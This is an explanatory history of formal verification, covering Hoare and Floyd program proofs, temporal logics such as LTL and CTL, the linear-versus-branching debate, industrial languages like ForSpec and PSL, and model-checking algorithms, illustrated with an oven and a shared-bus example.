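# The history of formal methods: model checking, theorem provers, and their use in aerospace, hardware and AI

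## What formal methods are and why engineers turned to them

Formal methods are techniques for describing a computer system in mathematical logic and checking, by proof or exhaustive calculation, whether it meets a stated requirement. The system may be a circuit, a program, a communication protocol or a set of rules for running a lift. Engineers have applied formal methods to processors, railway signalling, aircraft software and the controls of the Maeslant storm surge barrier in the Netherlands, and researchers are now trying them on AI systems. Huisman, Gurov and Malkis (2020) point out in *Formal Methods* that the methods are all based on precise notation. They differ in how much work they take, and stronger guarantees usually take more.

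### A machine with two buttons

A simple example is an industrial oven with a door button and a heat button. The door button opens the door if it is closed and closes it if it is open. The heat button switches the heater off if it is on, and switches it on if it is off and the door is closed. The oven has four possible states: closed and off, closed and on, open and off, and open and on. It starts closed and off. Each button press is a transition, a step from one state to the next, which may be the same state if the button has no effect.

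This description is called a model. It represents the system mathematically, usually as states and transitions, and the analysis runs on it. Merz's *An introduction to model checking* gives a general definition that is close to the oven example. A model consists of a set of states, some of them initial, a set of labels for actions, and a relation that lists which action leads from which state to which.

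The owner wants the heater never to be on while the door is open. Written in a formal language, this requirement is a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do or never do. Verifiers often write specifications in temporal logic, which can express what holds always, eventually or until something else happens. The oven violates the heater specification, because pressing the heat button and then the door button leaves the door open with the heater on. A sequence of steps that leads the model to violate the specification is called a counterexample, and a designer can replay it to see what went wrong.

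Suppose the designer changes the door button so that opening the door also cuts the heater. The transitions are now these:

| State | After the door button | After the heat button |
|---|---|---|
| closed, off | open, off | closed, on |
| closed, on | open, off | closed, off |
| open, off | closed, off | open, off |

The three rows lead only to one another, so they are the reachable states, the combinations of values the system can reach from its start. No sequence of presses leads to the fourth combination, in which the door is open and the heater is on. "If the door is open, the heater is off" is therefore an invariant, a condition true in every reachable state. Checking six table entries proves this for every sequence of presses, including those nobody will ever try.

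They have settled the question only for the model. If a worker levers the door open with a crowbar, the real oven immediately reaches the forbidden state. The result depends on an environment assumption, a condition on the world outside the system that the verifier takes for granted. Here, the assumption is that the door moves only when someone presses the button.

Merz used a program that performs the search automatically to check a larger case, a simple lift. Two of the conditions were that the lift never leaves the range of legal floors and never passes a floor where someone has called it. With four floors the program searched 6,151 states in 0.38 seconds, and with six it searched 194,556 in just under ten seconds. A third condition, that the lift eventually answers every call, also required assuming that a process able to act does not stay idle for ever.

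A verdict of "correct" is only reliable if the method is sound, meaning that it never declares a false claim proved. Shortcuts that save time or memory can make a method unsound. Merz explains that, to save memory, a search program may record a short numerical code for each state it has visited instead of the state itself. If two states share a code, the program treats the second as already visited and skips it, so it can miss violations in that state or in states reached through it. Every error the program reports is still a real error in the model, so the shortcut is useful for finding bugs, but it can't prove that the model is correct.

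### Why testing runs out

The usual alternative is testing, which means running the system on selected cases and checking the results. In his 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, Hoare estimated that testing often took more than half the time of a programming project and, with machine time priced realistically, two thirds or more of its cost, though he gave no data. The possible consequences he listed for an undetected error included a lost spacecraft and a world war.

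However much a project spends, its tests cover almost none of the system's possible states. A hundred one-bit memory cells, less than thirteen bytes, have 2^100 states, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Examining a billion of them every second would take some 40 trillion years. Many of those states may be unreachable, but a tester who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell which. In some devices every state is reachable, and Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), in *Model Checking*, give the example of an n-bit counter, which has 2^n states. The number of states can also grow exponentially with the number of parallel processes, since n processes with m states each may have m^n states together.

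A favourite example of the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra was a machine at his university that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There were 2^54 possible pairs of inputs. At 2^14 multiplications a second, testing them all would take 2^40 seconds, which Dijkstra rounded to 30,000 years in *On the reliability of programs*. Modern hardware doing a billion multiplications a second would take about seven months. But word lengths have also grown. Two 64-bit numbers form 2^128 pairs, which would take around 10^22 years to test at the same speed.

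Dijkstra concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs but never to show their absence". Testing a sample of cases can miss whole classes of critical ones. He also pointed out that if a program has N components, each correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of something like p^N. With a thousand components that are each 99 per cent certain to be correct, the program has about one chance in 23,000 of being correct. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they seldom are, but it is clear enough that adding components makes a correct program less likely. Dijkstra proposed using knowledge of a mechanism's internal structure, rather than treating it as a black box, to argue that if certain cases work, all the others must.

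### Proofs on paper

In June 1949, Alan Turing had proposed a way to make such arguments. The course notes *Software Specification* quote his advice that the programmer make a number of definite assertions, which a checker could take one at a time and from which the correctness of the whole program would easily follow. The survey *Fifty years of Hoare's logic* begins its account of program verification with Turing, followed by Robert Floyd, who turned the idea into a general method.

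Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, attached a proposition to every arrow of a program's flowchart. The verifier then proves, for each command, that if the proposition on the way in is true, the proposition on the way out will be true. Together, these proofs guarantee that a program that starts in a state satisfying the first proposition will, if it finishes, end in a state satisfying the last, whichever path it takes. Floyd used the word "counterexample" for a choice of values that makes a command's entry proposition true and its exit proposition false. He required that no command satisfying his conditions have a counterexample, and used the word "consistent" for this property, which is now called soundness.

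Hoare moved the method from flowcharts to program text. He wrote P{Q}R to mean that if the precondition P is true before program Q starts, the postcondition R will be true when Q finishes. His rule for assignment, the command that gives a variable a new value, works backwards from the postcondition. For a condition on x to hold after x := f, the same condition with f in place of x must hold beforehand. A second rule combines the proofs of two consecutive commands into one when the postcondition of the first is the precondition of the second.

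These rules are enough for a small program that swaps two numbers without a third variable. The lines in braces are the conditions, and a and b are the starting values.

```
{ x = a  and  y = b }
x := x + y
{ x − y = a  and  y = b }
y := x − y
{ y = a  and  x − y = b }
x := x − y
{ y = a  and  x = b }
```

The proof starts from the last line, which is what the programmer wants, and works upward. Substituting x − y for x gives the condition above the third command. Substituting x − y for y in that condition gives x − y = a and x − (x − y) = b, and the second part simplifies to y = b. Substituting x + y for x then gives (x + y) − y = a and y = b, which simplifies to the precondition. This completes the proof for every pair of non-negative whole numbers.

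It holds in ordinary mathematical arithmetic, but computers store numbers of limited size. Hoare tabulated three conventions for sums that grow too large, using a toy computer that has only the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3. Suppose the program starts with x = 3 and y = 2. If sums stop at the maximum, 3 + 2 gives 3, and the program ends with x = 2 and y = 1, losing the original 3. If arithmetic wraps round past the maximum to 0 (and subtraction wraps back the other way), the program ends correctly, with x = 2 and y = 3. Under the strictest convention, an oversized sum has no result, and the program never finishes. The step from (x + y) − y to x therefore needs an environment assumption about the computer, and Hoare wanted programmers to state any such assumption among the preconditions.

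Loops are harder, since nobody knows in advance how many times they will repeat. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The remainder r starts at x and the quotient q at 0, and while y is no larger than r, the program subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. Dividing 17 by 5 takes r through 17, 12, 7 and 2 while q goes through 0, 1, 2 and 3. At each stage x = r + y × q, an equation called the loop's invariant. It holds at the start and each repetition preserves it, so it still holds at the end, when r is also smaller than y. Together, these two facts show that q and r are the correct quotient and remainder.

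Finding the right invariant takes invention, because a condition can be true in every reachable state and still be useless in a proof of this kind. For example, a counter that starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step, returning to 0 after 4, never shows 5. But a step can make the condition "the counter does not show 5" false, because 3 satisfies it and 3 + 2 is 5. The verifier has to think of a stronger condition, "the counter shows 0, 2 or 4", which every step preserves. Merz calls such conditions inductive invariants, and proofs by deduction depend on them.

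A theorem in Hoare's notation also does not guarantee that the program finishes. If y is 0, the division program keeps subtracting 0 forever, but the theorem about it remains true because it covers only runs that finish. Floyd had already shown how to prove that a program finishes, by naming a quantity that decreases with every step and cannot decrease indefinitely. In the division program, r is such a quantity when y is greater than 0.

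Hoare's formal proof of the division program took twelve lines and two lemmas, and he himself called it excessively tedious. Proofs grew faster than the programs they covered. E. Allen Emerson, later one of the inventors of model checking, recalled in an interview with Communications of the ACM "something like 15-page papers proving that a half-page program was correct". He was speaking from memory, and his own method had displaced the one he was describing. But advocates of proof complained too. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra proved a simple search loop correct, then wrote that the pomp and length of the proof infuriated him. He conceded that a programmer who had to supply such a proof for every loop could never write a program of any size.

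Proofs were long, and when a person failed to find one, there was often no way in practice to tell why. In *A. M. Turing Award Oral History Interview with E. Allen Emerson* (Wahl, 2019), Emerson said that the person might have lacked ingenuity or been overwhelmed by formulas, or the program might have been wrong.

### Two ways to bring in the machine

Both responses to this handed work to the computer. One, model checking, replaced the construction of proofs with a program that checks a specification against every behaviour of a finite model. Edmund Clarke and Emerson in the United States and, independently, Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France published methods for doing this in 1981. Model checking does for a large system what the table did for the oven, and when the model violates the specification, it can supply a counterexample, which a failed proof did not.

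The other response was to keep the proof and mechanise the checking. Floyd had foreseen a similar approach in 1967, in which the programmer would attach propositions to a flowchart's entrances and to one arrow in each innermost loop, and a verifying program would fill in the rest and try to prove them. But the approach that became widespread was the interactive theorem prover, in which a person guides the proof and the machine checks each step. Only a small part of the program, the proof kernel, can accept a statement as proved.

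Uribe's *Combinations of Model Checking and Theorem Proving* describes the strengths of the two approaches as complementary, and the small examples show this. Checking the oven takes patience rather than ingenuity, but the method works because the oven has so few states. The exchange program has infinitely many starting values, and the proof covers them all in three substitutions, but someone has to think of the proof first.

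Either way, the verifier begins with the requirement. Emerson told Communications of the ACM that people at that stage have a vague idea of the program they want, or perhaps a committee's description in English prose. Huisman and colleagues cite an estimate that turning this into a specification can take about 30 per cent of a project's time before anyone writes code. Then the verifier builds the model and checks it, or constructs the proof. The result has to be useful to someone, whether a manufacturer about to commit a chip to production, an authority deciding whether to approve flight software, or a designer worried that a pilot will misread the autopilot. Even after the proof is finished, someone has to judge whether the specification captured what people wanted, whether the model matches the machine, and whether the assumptions about the environment hold where the machine will run.

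## Writing the requirement: temporal logic

Hoare's theorems cover only runs that finish, but an operating system, a telephone exchange or the controller inside a chip is supposed to run until someone switches it off. If an operating system never stops, a verifier could prove any statement about its final state, even a false one such as 2 + 2 = 5, and such a proof would not show whether the system answers requests.

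Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, objected that the classical approach had ignored programs such as operating systems, for which halting is "rather an abnormal situation". He proposed to specify them by what happens while they run. One such specification is an invariant. Another, which he called eventuality, is that whenever one situation arises, a second will eventually follow. For example, an operating system could be required to eventually grant every request for a resource.

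Verifiers could already write such statements by giving every event an explicit time, as in "if a request arrives at time t1, there is a later time t2 at which the system grants it". Pnueli thought this too powerful, because it obscured which properties of time a proof needed, and he found a simpler language in philosophy.

### A logic of tenses

The philosopher Arthur Prior wanted to know whether people can have free will if a deity infallibly knows the future. *From Church and Prior to PSL* (Vardi, 2008) quotes Prior's wife, Mary, who remembered him waking her one night in 1953 to say he thought one could make a formalised tense logic. His 1957 book *Time and Modality* extended ordinary logic with operators for "sometime in the future" and "sometime in the past". Both refer to an unstated "now", so the same formula can be true today and false tomorrow.

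In his 1968 doctoral dissertation, Hans Kamp added the operators "until" and "since" to temporal logic. He proved that, when time is a sequence of numbered moments, the resulting logic can express exactly what can be expressed with explicit variables for moments and the relation "earlier than". The explicit times that Pnueli wanted to avoid therefore add no expressive power when a requirement concerns only the order of events.

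Pnueli took his operators from a tense logic that Nicholas Rescher and Alasdair Urquhart had studied. He dropped the operators for the past and counted the present as part of the future. This logic became linear temporal logic, or LTL, after the operators "next" and "until" were added. An LTL formula describes a run, which is an infinite sequence of states numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on.

| Formula | Reading | True at moment i if |
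|---|---|---|
| X p | next p | p is true at moment i + 1 |
| F p | eventually p | p is true at moment i or at some later moment |
| G p | always p | p is true at moment i and at every later moment |
| p U q | p until q | q is true at some moment j, no earlier than i, and p is true at every moment from i until just before j |

The letters p and q can stand for simple facts about a state or for whole formulas, so the operators can be nested. GF p means that p is true infinitely often, so however long the run has gone on, p will be true again. FG p means that from some moment on p stays true. A lamp that blinks forever satisfies GF "on" but not FG "on". A system satisfies an LTL formula if every run from its starting state does. The simple facts describe the system, which is a limitation when the question is what a pilot believes the system is doing.

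In 1980, Pnueli and three colleagues proved that LTL, without past operators, can express everything about a run that the logic with explicit moments can. The computer scientist Albert Meyer remarked that this made LTL "theoretically uninteresting". Vardi considers that too pessimistic, partly because LTL is easier to reason about by computer. A program can decide whether some run satisfies an LTL formula using memory that grows only polynomially with the formula's length. For the logic with explicit moments, no tower of exponentials of fixed height can bound the time this decision takes.

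### Two processes and a bus

Suppose two processes in a computer share a bus, a set of wires that only one of them can use at a time. Each process is idle (N), trying to get the bus (T) or using it (C). An idle process may start trying at any moment, a trying process may take the bus if the other is not using it, and a process using the bus may release it and become idle. One process moves at a time, and both start idle. The designer has two requirements, that the processes never use the bus together and that whoever tries for it eventually gets it. In LTL they are:

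```
G ¬(C1 ∧ C2)
G (T1 → F C1)   and   G (T2 → F C2)
```

The signs ¬, ∧ and → mean "not", "and" and "implies".

Leslie Lamport, then at the research institute SRI International, described this distinction in general terms in *"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"* (1980). He wrote that verifiers want to prove two fundamental types of property, which are safety, meaning that something bad never happens, and liveness, meaning that something good must eventually happen. Hoare's theorems are about safety, since they rule out finishing with the wrong answer, while Floyd's proof that a program finishes is about liveness.

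The two fail differently. A run violates the first bus requirement at a definite moment, when both processes are using the bus, and everything after that moment is irrelevant. Here it never happens, because no process takes the bus while the other has it. A violation of the second requirement has no such moment. A process that has waited for a million steps might still get the bus on the next one, so only an infinite run can be a counterexample. In a finite model, a path that leads into a loop is enough. Writing the state of process 1 first, the bus has this one:

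```
(N,N) → (T,N) → (T,T) → (T,C) → back to (T,N)
```

Process 2 takes the bus, releases it, tries again and takes it again, while process 1 waits for ever. No designer would expect a reasonable scheduler to allow this, but nothing in the model forbids it. The verifier can add an environment assumption about the scheduler, and has to choose the right one. Lamport distinguished several kinds of fairness. Under the weaker, a process cannot remain ready to move for ever without getting a turn. The loop survives this assumption, because process 1 is blocked each time process 2 has the bus and so is never ready continuously. Under strong fairness, a process cannot be ready infinitely often without getting a turn, and that excludes the loop. LTL can express the assumption for a waiting process 1, in a form close to one that Merz gives:

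```
GF (T1 ∧ ¬C2) → GF C1
```

If process 1 is trying infinitely often while the bus is free, it gets the bus infinitely often. With strong fairness for both processes, the second requirement holds too. Process 2 must eventually release the bus, since it is always ready to, and process 1 must eventually get a turn while the bus is free.

### One future or many

In September 1958, Prior received a letter from Saul Kripke, a high-school student in Omaha, Nebraska. Prior had been treating time as a line. Kripke suggested that if the future is open, each moment has several possible next moments, each with several of its own, so time forms a tree. Prior later developed theories of branching time, and computer scientists adopted both the linear and branching models.

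The best-known branching logic for programs is computation tree logic, or CTL, which Clarke and Emerson introduced in 1981. It puts a path quantifier, either A ("for all futures") or E ("for some future"), in front of each temporal operator. AF p means that p is inevitable, and EF p means only that p is possible. The bus requirements look almost the same in CTL as before.

| Requirement | LTL | CTL |
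|---|---|---|
| Never both using the bus | G ¬(C1 ∧ C2) | AG ¬(C1 ∧ C2) |
| Process 1, if trying, eventually gets it | G (T1 → F C1) | AG (T1 → AF C1) |

Lamport observed that the linear and branching readings are equivalent for safety and liveness requirements of these forms. The two logics differ on other requirements, and each can express some that the other cannot.

A designer may want to know that the system can always get back to a state where both processes are idle. In CTL this is AG EF (N1 ∧ N2). It is true of the bus, because from every reachable state some sequence of moves leads back to (N,N). No LTL formula can express this property, because an LTL formula that is true of every run of a system stays true when some of the runs are removed. If a formula did express it, that formula would be true of the bus, and would stay true if we removed every run except the one in which process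 1 waits for ever. But in the system that remains, the two processes can never again be idle together. Lamport's proof that linear time cannot express possibility uses the same idea.

In the other direction, take a machine whose lamp is on at the start. The machine may stay in that state for ever, or it may switch the lamp off for one step and then on again permanently. In every run, the lamp is eventually on for good, so the LTL formula FG "on" is true. The natural CTL translation, AF AG "on", is false. If the machine stays in its starting state for ever, the lamp is never certain to stay on, because the machine could still switch it off. Lamport proved that his branching logic had no formula equivalent to FG p. This matters because strong fairness, which says that a process either gets a turn or is never ready from some moment on, is a condition of the same type.

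Lamport thought that concurrent programs needed linear time. A concurrent program has many possible runs, but only one of them actually happens, and the verifier wants to know about that one. He also constantly argued that if p never happened, the program would make it happen, so p must eventually happen. This assumes that p either happens eventually or never does, but in a tree of futures p may happen in some and not in others, so the argument fails. He recommended branching time for algorithms that pursue all possibilities at once and succeed if any of them does. In a later note on *'Sometime' is Sometimes 'Not Never'*, he recalled that he had attended a seminar on Pnueli's logic around 1978 for fun, sure that it was "some kind of abstract nonsense".

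Lamport's comparison had a technical flaw, which Clarke, in *The Birth of Model Checking*, likened to comparing apples and oranges. Clarke credited Emerson and Joseph Halpern with fixing it. In *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited*, they defined a larger logic called CTL*, in which A or E can stand in front of any linear formula, so that one language includes the formulas of both LTL and CTL. The conclusion that neither LTL nor CTL contains the other still held. Lamport had already argued against settling the matter by building a larger logic. He thought temporal logic was meant to hide irrelevant details, and that it was misguided to assume that a more expressive system is better.

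Checking speed seemed to favour branching time. For a model of size m and a formula of size n, Clarke, Emerson and Aravinda Prasad Sistla could check a CTL formula in time proportional to m × n. The LTL method that Orna Lichtenstein and Pnueli published in 1985 takes time proportional to m multiplied by an exponential in n. If the exponential is 2^n, checking a formula of size 5 on a model of size one million takes 5 million steps in CTL and 32 million in LTL. For a formula of size 20, the figures are 20 million and about a trillion. Lichtenstein and Pnueli replied that the formulas people write are short, while models are enormous, and both methods are linear in the size of the model. Emerson and Lei still called the dispute a point of "continuing controversy" in *Modalities for Model Checking* (1985). Clarke credits them with showing that CTL* is no harder to check than LTL, so checking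 time was not a reason to give up the path quantifiers.

### What the chip makers chose

By 1995, several design projects at Intel were using a model checker, and its users found that CTL was not expressive enough. Intel's tool group wrote its own linear language, and in 1997 began work on a successor with Vardi's help. He proposed LTL, but Intel's engineers told him it was not expressive enough either.

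Hardware engineers count clock cycles, but LTL has limited ability to express counting. Clarke and colleagues give the example "p is true at moments 0, 2, 4 and so on", which no LTL formula expresses. The formula p ∧ G(p → XX p) is too strong. It requires p to be true at the start and, whenever p is true, to be true again two steps later. If p also happens to be true at moment 1, which the original requirement allows, the formula requires p at moments 3, 5, 7 and every later odd moment.

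Vardi offered two extensions of LTL that remove this limit. The Intel team rejected both because validation engineers, who typically had only a basic familiarity with logic, would find them too hard. In 1998 his colleague Avner Landver asked about regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. Vardi answered that they were equivalent to one of the extensions the team had turned down. Intel released the resulting language, ForSpec, in 2000. Its main construct has the form "pattern triggers formula":

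```
(true*, send, !cancel) triggers sent
```

Here true* matches any number of steps, and the exclamation mark means "not". The line means that whenever a step with "send" is followed by a step without "cancel", "sent" must be true in that second step. Even moments are now easy to describe too, since the pattern true, (true, true)* matches every stretch that starts at moment 0 and ends at an even moment. ForSpec also had constructs for multiple clocks and for reset signals that cut a check short, which the research literature had mostly not covered.

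In the same year Accellera, an industry standards body, began work on a common property specification language, PSL. Motorola, Intel, Verisity and IBM each contributed a language. IBM's, called Sugar, was based on a branching-time logic. The committee chose Sugar as its starting point in 2003, then adopted the main features of ForSpec. *A Practical Introduction to PSL* describes the same change, from a convenient shorthand for CTL to a language based on LTL. PSL kept a branching-time extension and became an IEEE standard in October 2005. The other major industrial language, SystemVerilog Assertions, essentially grew out of PSL's regular-expression part, which verification engineers liked best.

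Vardi, in *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic*, calls the outcome a political win for IBM and a technical win for Intel. He helped design Intel's language and had argued for linear time throughout, so this is the winning side's account. Still, the technical content of PSL supports him, and his slides quote a July 2009 email from Clarke: "I no longer want to be considered a proponent of Branching Time Logic." In the Turing lecture that he, Clarke and Sifakis published that November, Emerson described the debate as ongoing and wrote that linear time gained its simplicity by giving up significant expressiveness. Industry had settled on a linear language, but only after adding something that neither side's original logic had.

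### How a requirement goes wrong

Clarke's list of objections to model checking included the difficulty of writing specifications. He agreed that it is hard, but said the problem may be partly one of education. Even two short requirements for a bus are easy to get wrong.

Requirements may contradict each other. Merz points out that if process 2 never releases the bus once it has it, no design can both prevent the processes from sharing the bus and give it to process 1 whenever process 1 requests it. A designer who wants each process to get the bus one step after trying might write G(T1 → X C1) and G(T2 → X C2). Together with the rule against sharing, these cannot be met if both processes try at once. A program that looks for a run satisfying all three formulas will still find one, in which the processes never try at the same moment. To expose the conflict, the verifier has to add F(T1 ∧ T2),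 which means that both are trying at some moment.

Omissions are harder to find, because nothing in the formulas points to what is missing. The original bus requirements do not forbid a process from taking the bus without trying for it first. They also allow process 2 to use the bus a million times while process 1 waits, provided that process 1 gets it in the end. Merz gives a formula that limits this, using the operator W ("unless"), where p W q means that p stays true until q becomes true, or for ever if q never does. In the letters of the bus example it is:

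```
G (T1 ∧ T2 → (¬C2 W (C2 W (¬C2 W C1))))
```

When both processes are trying to get the bus, there is a period when process 2 does not have it, then one when it does, then another when it does not, and then process 1 gets it. Any of these periods may be empty or last for ever, but process 2 can get the bus before process 1 at most once. "Eventually" also sets no deadline. Pnueli left aside whether a system responds within ten milliseconds or ten seconds. A verifier who wants an answer within three steps can write G(T1 → X(C1 ∨ X(C1 ∨ X C1))), where ∨ means "or", but a formula like this becomes unwieldy for three thousand steps. Clarke listed "have I checked enough properties?" among the open challenges for model checking.

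A requirement can also be true for a useless reason. "If p then q" is true whenever p is false, so G(T1 → F C1) is true of any system in which process 1 never tries for the bus. If a typing error in the model leaves process 1 idle forever, the checker correctly reports that every request by process 1 leads to a grant, because there are no requests. Such a result is called vacuous. Unlike a failure, it comes without a counterexample, so an engineer has no reason to look at it again.

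One way to detect this is to replace part of the formula with "false" or "true" and check the design again. Replacing F C1 with "false" gives G(T1 → false), which means that process 1 never tries. A sound design should fail this check, and the counterexample shows a run in which process 1 does try. Replacing T1 with "true" catches a different fault. The formula then means that process 1 gets the bus again and again whether it asks or not. If the design also passes this check, the request made no difference to the original result.

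Environment assumptions can make a whole set of results vacuous, because the checker examines only runs that satisfy them. A verifier might assume in one place that process 2 uses the bus infinitely often and in another that it eventually stays idle forever. No run satisfies both assumptions, so every requirement passes, even the requirement that both processes use the bus all the time. The verifier can detect the mistake by having the checker try to prove "false" under the same assumptions, which succeeds only when no run satisfies them.

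## Checking every reachable state: model checking

In January 1981, Clarke, then at Harvard, attended a conference where Mordechai Ben-Ari, Zohar Manna and Pnueli presented a paper on branching-time logic. He had trouble understanding the longer formulas, so he spent several hours drawing small state graphs and working out which formulas were true of them. His first guess was often wrong. As he recalled in *25 Years of Model Checking*, edited by Grumberg and Veith, he looked for a way to automate the exercise, then realized that such a program could check communication protocols, which engineers often described as state machines.

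Emerson, Clarke's doctoral student, was writing a thesis on how to derive a concurrent program from a CTL specification. That method took exponential time, and the designer first had to specify the whole program in temporal logic. Checking an existing design against one requirement at a time avoided both difficulties. Clarke and Emerson (1981) still named their paper, *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic*, after the derivation of programs and presented the checker second. They reported that an experimental version of the checker already ran on a DEC 11/70 at Harvard. They discovered an error in how it handled fairness while demonstrating it to the visiting protocol researcher Gregor Bochmann.

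In the passage Clarke later singled out from the paper, the two argued that "proof construction is unnecessary in the case of finite state concurrent systems". A program could search the graph of states instead. They called the method model checking because logicians call a structure a model of a formula when the formula is true in it. "Model" here does not mean a simplified copy of a machine.

At the University of Grenoble, Sifakis and his student Queille had reached almost the same method. Their system, CESAR, translated a description of communicating processes into a state graph and evaluated branching-time formulas on it. A technical report appeared in June 1981 and the conference paper in April 1982. Their logic had no "until" operator, and they did not handle fairness in that paper or analyse the running time, but Clarke regarded the work as an independent discovery.

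Searching all the states of a protocol predates model checking. Bochmann published a way of doing it in 1978, and a program by Gerard Holzmann found an error in AT&T's telephone switching software on 21 November 1980. Pnueli's 1977 paper contained a theorem that a program can decide any LTL formula on a finite system, though Clarke notes that the reference Pnueli gave for the decisive step did not indicate an efficient algorithm. Bochmann told Clarke that model checking had added nothing new to state exploration, but that temporal logic was a more elegant way to express liveness. Clarke disagreed about state exploration, pointing to later work on searching larger state spaces, but Bochmann seems right about model checking as it stood in 1981. Clarke, Emerson, Queille and Sifakis had combined an existing kind of search with an existing logic, so that one program could check any requirement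 the logic could express.

### Labelling the states

Given a model and a CTL formula, the checker finds all the states in which the formula is true. It splits the formula into its parts and starts with the shortest, writing on each state the parts that are true there. By the time it reaches a longer part, it has already labelled the states with everything that part depends on. Clarke and colleagues reduce CTL to a few rules:

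| Part | States that receive the label |
|---|---|
| ¬f | every state without the label f |
| f ∧ g | every state with both labels |
| EX f | every state with a transition to a state labelled f |
| E[f U g] | every state labelled g, then, repeatedly, every state labelled f that has a transition to a state already given the new label |
| EG f | every state on a loop whose states are all labelled f, then, repeatedly, every state labelled f that has a transition to a state already given the new label |

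The other operators follow from these. For example, AF p is ¬EG ¬p, because p is inevitable when no path avoids it for ever.

For the bus, the checker first needs the graph. In this table the state of process 1 again comes first.

| State | Next states |
|---|---|
| (N,N) | (T,N), (N,T) |
| (T,N) | (C,N), (T,T) |
| (N,T) | (T,T), (N,C) |
| (T,T) | (C,T), (T,C) |
| (C,N) | (N,N), (C,T) |
| (N,C) | (N,N), (T,C) |
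| (C,T) | (N,T) |
| (T,C) | (T,N) |

Starting from (N,N), the search has found three states after one step, six after two and eight after three. A fourth step adds none. The missing ninth combination is (C,C), so the processes never use the bus together and the safety requirement holds.

The liveness requirement for process 1 is AG(T1 → AF C1). To label the states with AF C1, the checker sets aside (C,N) and (C,T), where process 1 has the bus, and searches the other six states for loops. One loop goes from (N,N) to (N,T) to (N,C) and back, and process 1 never requests the bus. The other goes from (T,N) to (T,T) to (T,C) and back, and process 1 waits forever. All six states lie on a loop that avoids C1, so AF C1 is true only in (C,N) and (C,T). The requirement fails because process 1 is trying to get the bus in (T,N), (T,T) and (T,C) but is not guaranteed to succeed.

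The designer can also change the bus instead of assuming a fair scheduler. The new bus remembers which process tried first and serves that one first. This splits (T,T) into two states, (T,T)₁ and (T,T)₂, where the subscript gives the process that tried first. From (T,N) the bus can now reach only (T,T)₁, and from there only (C,T). From (N,T) it can reach (T,T)₂, and from there only (T,C). The model has nine reachable states.

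The checker can also compute AF C1 for both models in another way that later became more important. AF C1 is true in a state if process 1 has the bus in that state, or if AF C1 is true in all the next states. The set of states where AF C1 is true is therefore a fixpoint, a set that this rule leaves unchanged. It is the smallest such set, and the checker finds it by starting from the empty set and applying the rule until the set stops changing.

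| Round | Added with eight states | Added with nine states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (C,N), (C,T) | (C,N), (C,T) |
| 2 | none | (T,T)₁ |
| 3 | | (T,N) |
| 4 | | (T,C) |
| 5 | | (T,T)₂ |
| 6 | | none |

In the nine-state model, the set includes all four states in which process 1 is trying, so the requirement holds. The set excludes (N,N), (N,T) and (N,C) because process 1 may stay idle forever. This does not violate the requirement, which applies only when a process requests the bus.

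Emerson's original fixpoint method took time proportional to the length of the formula multiplied by the square of the number of states. Clarke doubted that it could have handled a thousand states. *Automatic Verification Of Finite State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1983) describes an improved algorithm, which takes time proportional to the length of the formula multiplied by the number of states plus transitions. To check AF C1, the algorithm follows transitions from a state until it either reaches C1 or returns to a state on its current path, and so has found a loop that avoids C1. It visits each state only once. The formula T1 → AF C1, rewritten as ¬T1 ∨ AF C1, has five parts, and the eight-state bus has fourteen transitions, so the check takes 5 × (8 + 14), or 110, units of work. For a model with 10,000 states and 20,000 transitions,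 the improved method needs 30,000 units for each part of the formula, compared with 100 million for the original method.

Clarke programmed this algorithm himself in a checker named EMC. It handled models with 10,000 to 100,000 states at about 100 states a second, so the largest took about 15 minutes. It could also restrict the search to fair runs. The test case was the alternating bit protocol, in which a sender repeats each message until the receiver acknowledges it, and a single extra bit lets the receiver recognise duplicates. The requirement that the receiver eventually accepts every message was false, because the channel could lose the message every time. The requirement held when Clarke and his colleagues restricted the check to runs that return to the initial state infinitely often. This restriction is an environment assumption about the channel, so the result does not apply if the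 line is cut.

EMC did not print counterexamples. Michael Browne, another of Clarke's students, added them to a successor in 1984, and Clarke and colleagues wrote in their Turing lecture that some people use model checking just for this feature. Clarke told Communications of the ACM that at first theoreticians found model checking trivial and system builders found it too theoretical.

### How fast the states multiply

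Sceptics had good reason to doubt that the method would work in practice, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of processes. With n processes on the simple bus, there are 2^n states in which no process has the bus, since each is either idle or trying, and n × 2^(n−1) in which one process has it and each of the others is idle or trying. Two processes give 8 states, ten give 6,144 and twenty give 11.5 million. At EMC's speed, checking twenty processes would take 32 hours and checking forty would take over 7,000 years.

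This growth is called state explosion, and no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case unless P and PSPACE, two classes of problem that most computer scientists believe to be different, are the same. But the designs engineers build are rarely the worst case. They have regular structure, processes that mostly run independently, and data that is irrelevant to the requirement. Each later remedy exploits one of these features.

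### Automata, and one order instead of many

In 1986, Moshe Vardi and Pierre Wolper proposed checking an LTL requirement by negating it and building an automaton that accepts exactly the infinite runs that violate the requirement. The checker then runs the model and the automaton together, and any run that both allow is a counterexample.

A violation of G(T1 → F C1) is a run in which process 1 starts waiting and never gets the bus. The automaton that detects such runs needs only two states. It can stay in the first indefinitely, may move to the second whenever process 1 is trying, and can continue from there only while process 1 does not have the bus. It accepts a run if it visits the second state infinitely often. Pairing its two states with the eight states of the bus gives 16 combinations, of which 11 are reachable. The checker searches these depth first, and whenever it reaches a combination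 containing the automaton's second state, it starts another search to see whether that combination can lead back to itself. The combination of (T,N) and the second state can, through the loop seen earlier.

The checker can build the combinations as it goes and stop at the first counterexample, often long before it has explored the whole model. The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula it came from, which is why checking LTL can take exponential time.

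Most LTL checkers that store states one by one use a variant of this construction. The best known is SPIN, which Holzmann developed from his earlier protocol verifiers and first completed in 1989. Users originally wrote the violating automaton by hand. In 1995 Doron Peled added a converter that produced it from an LTL formula.

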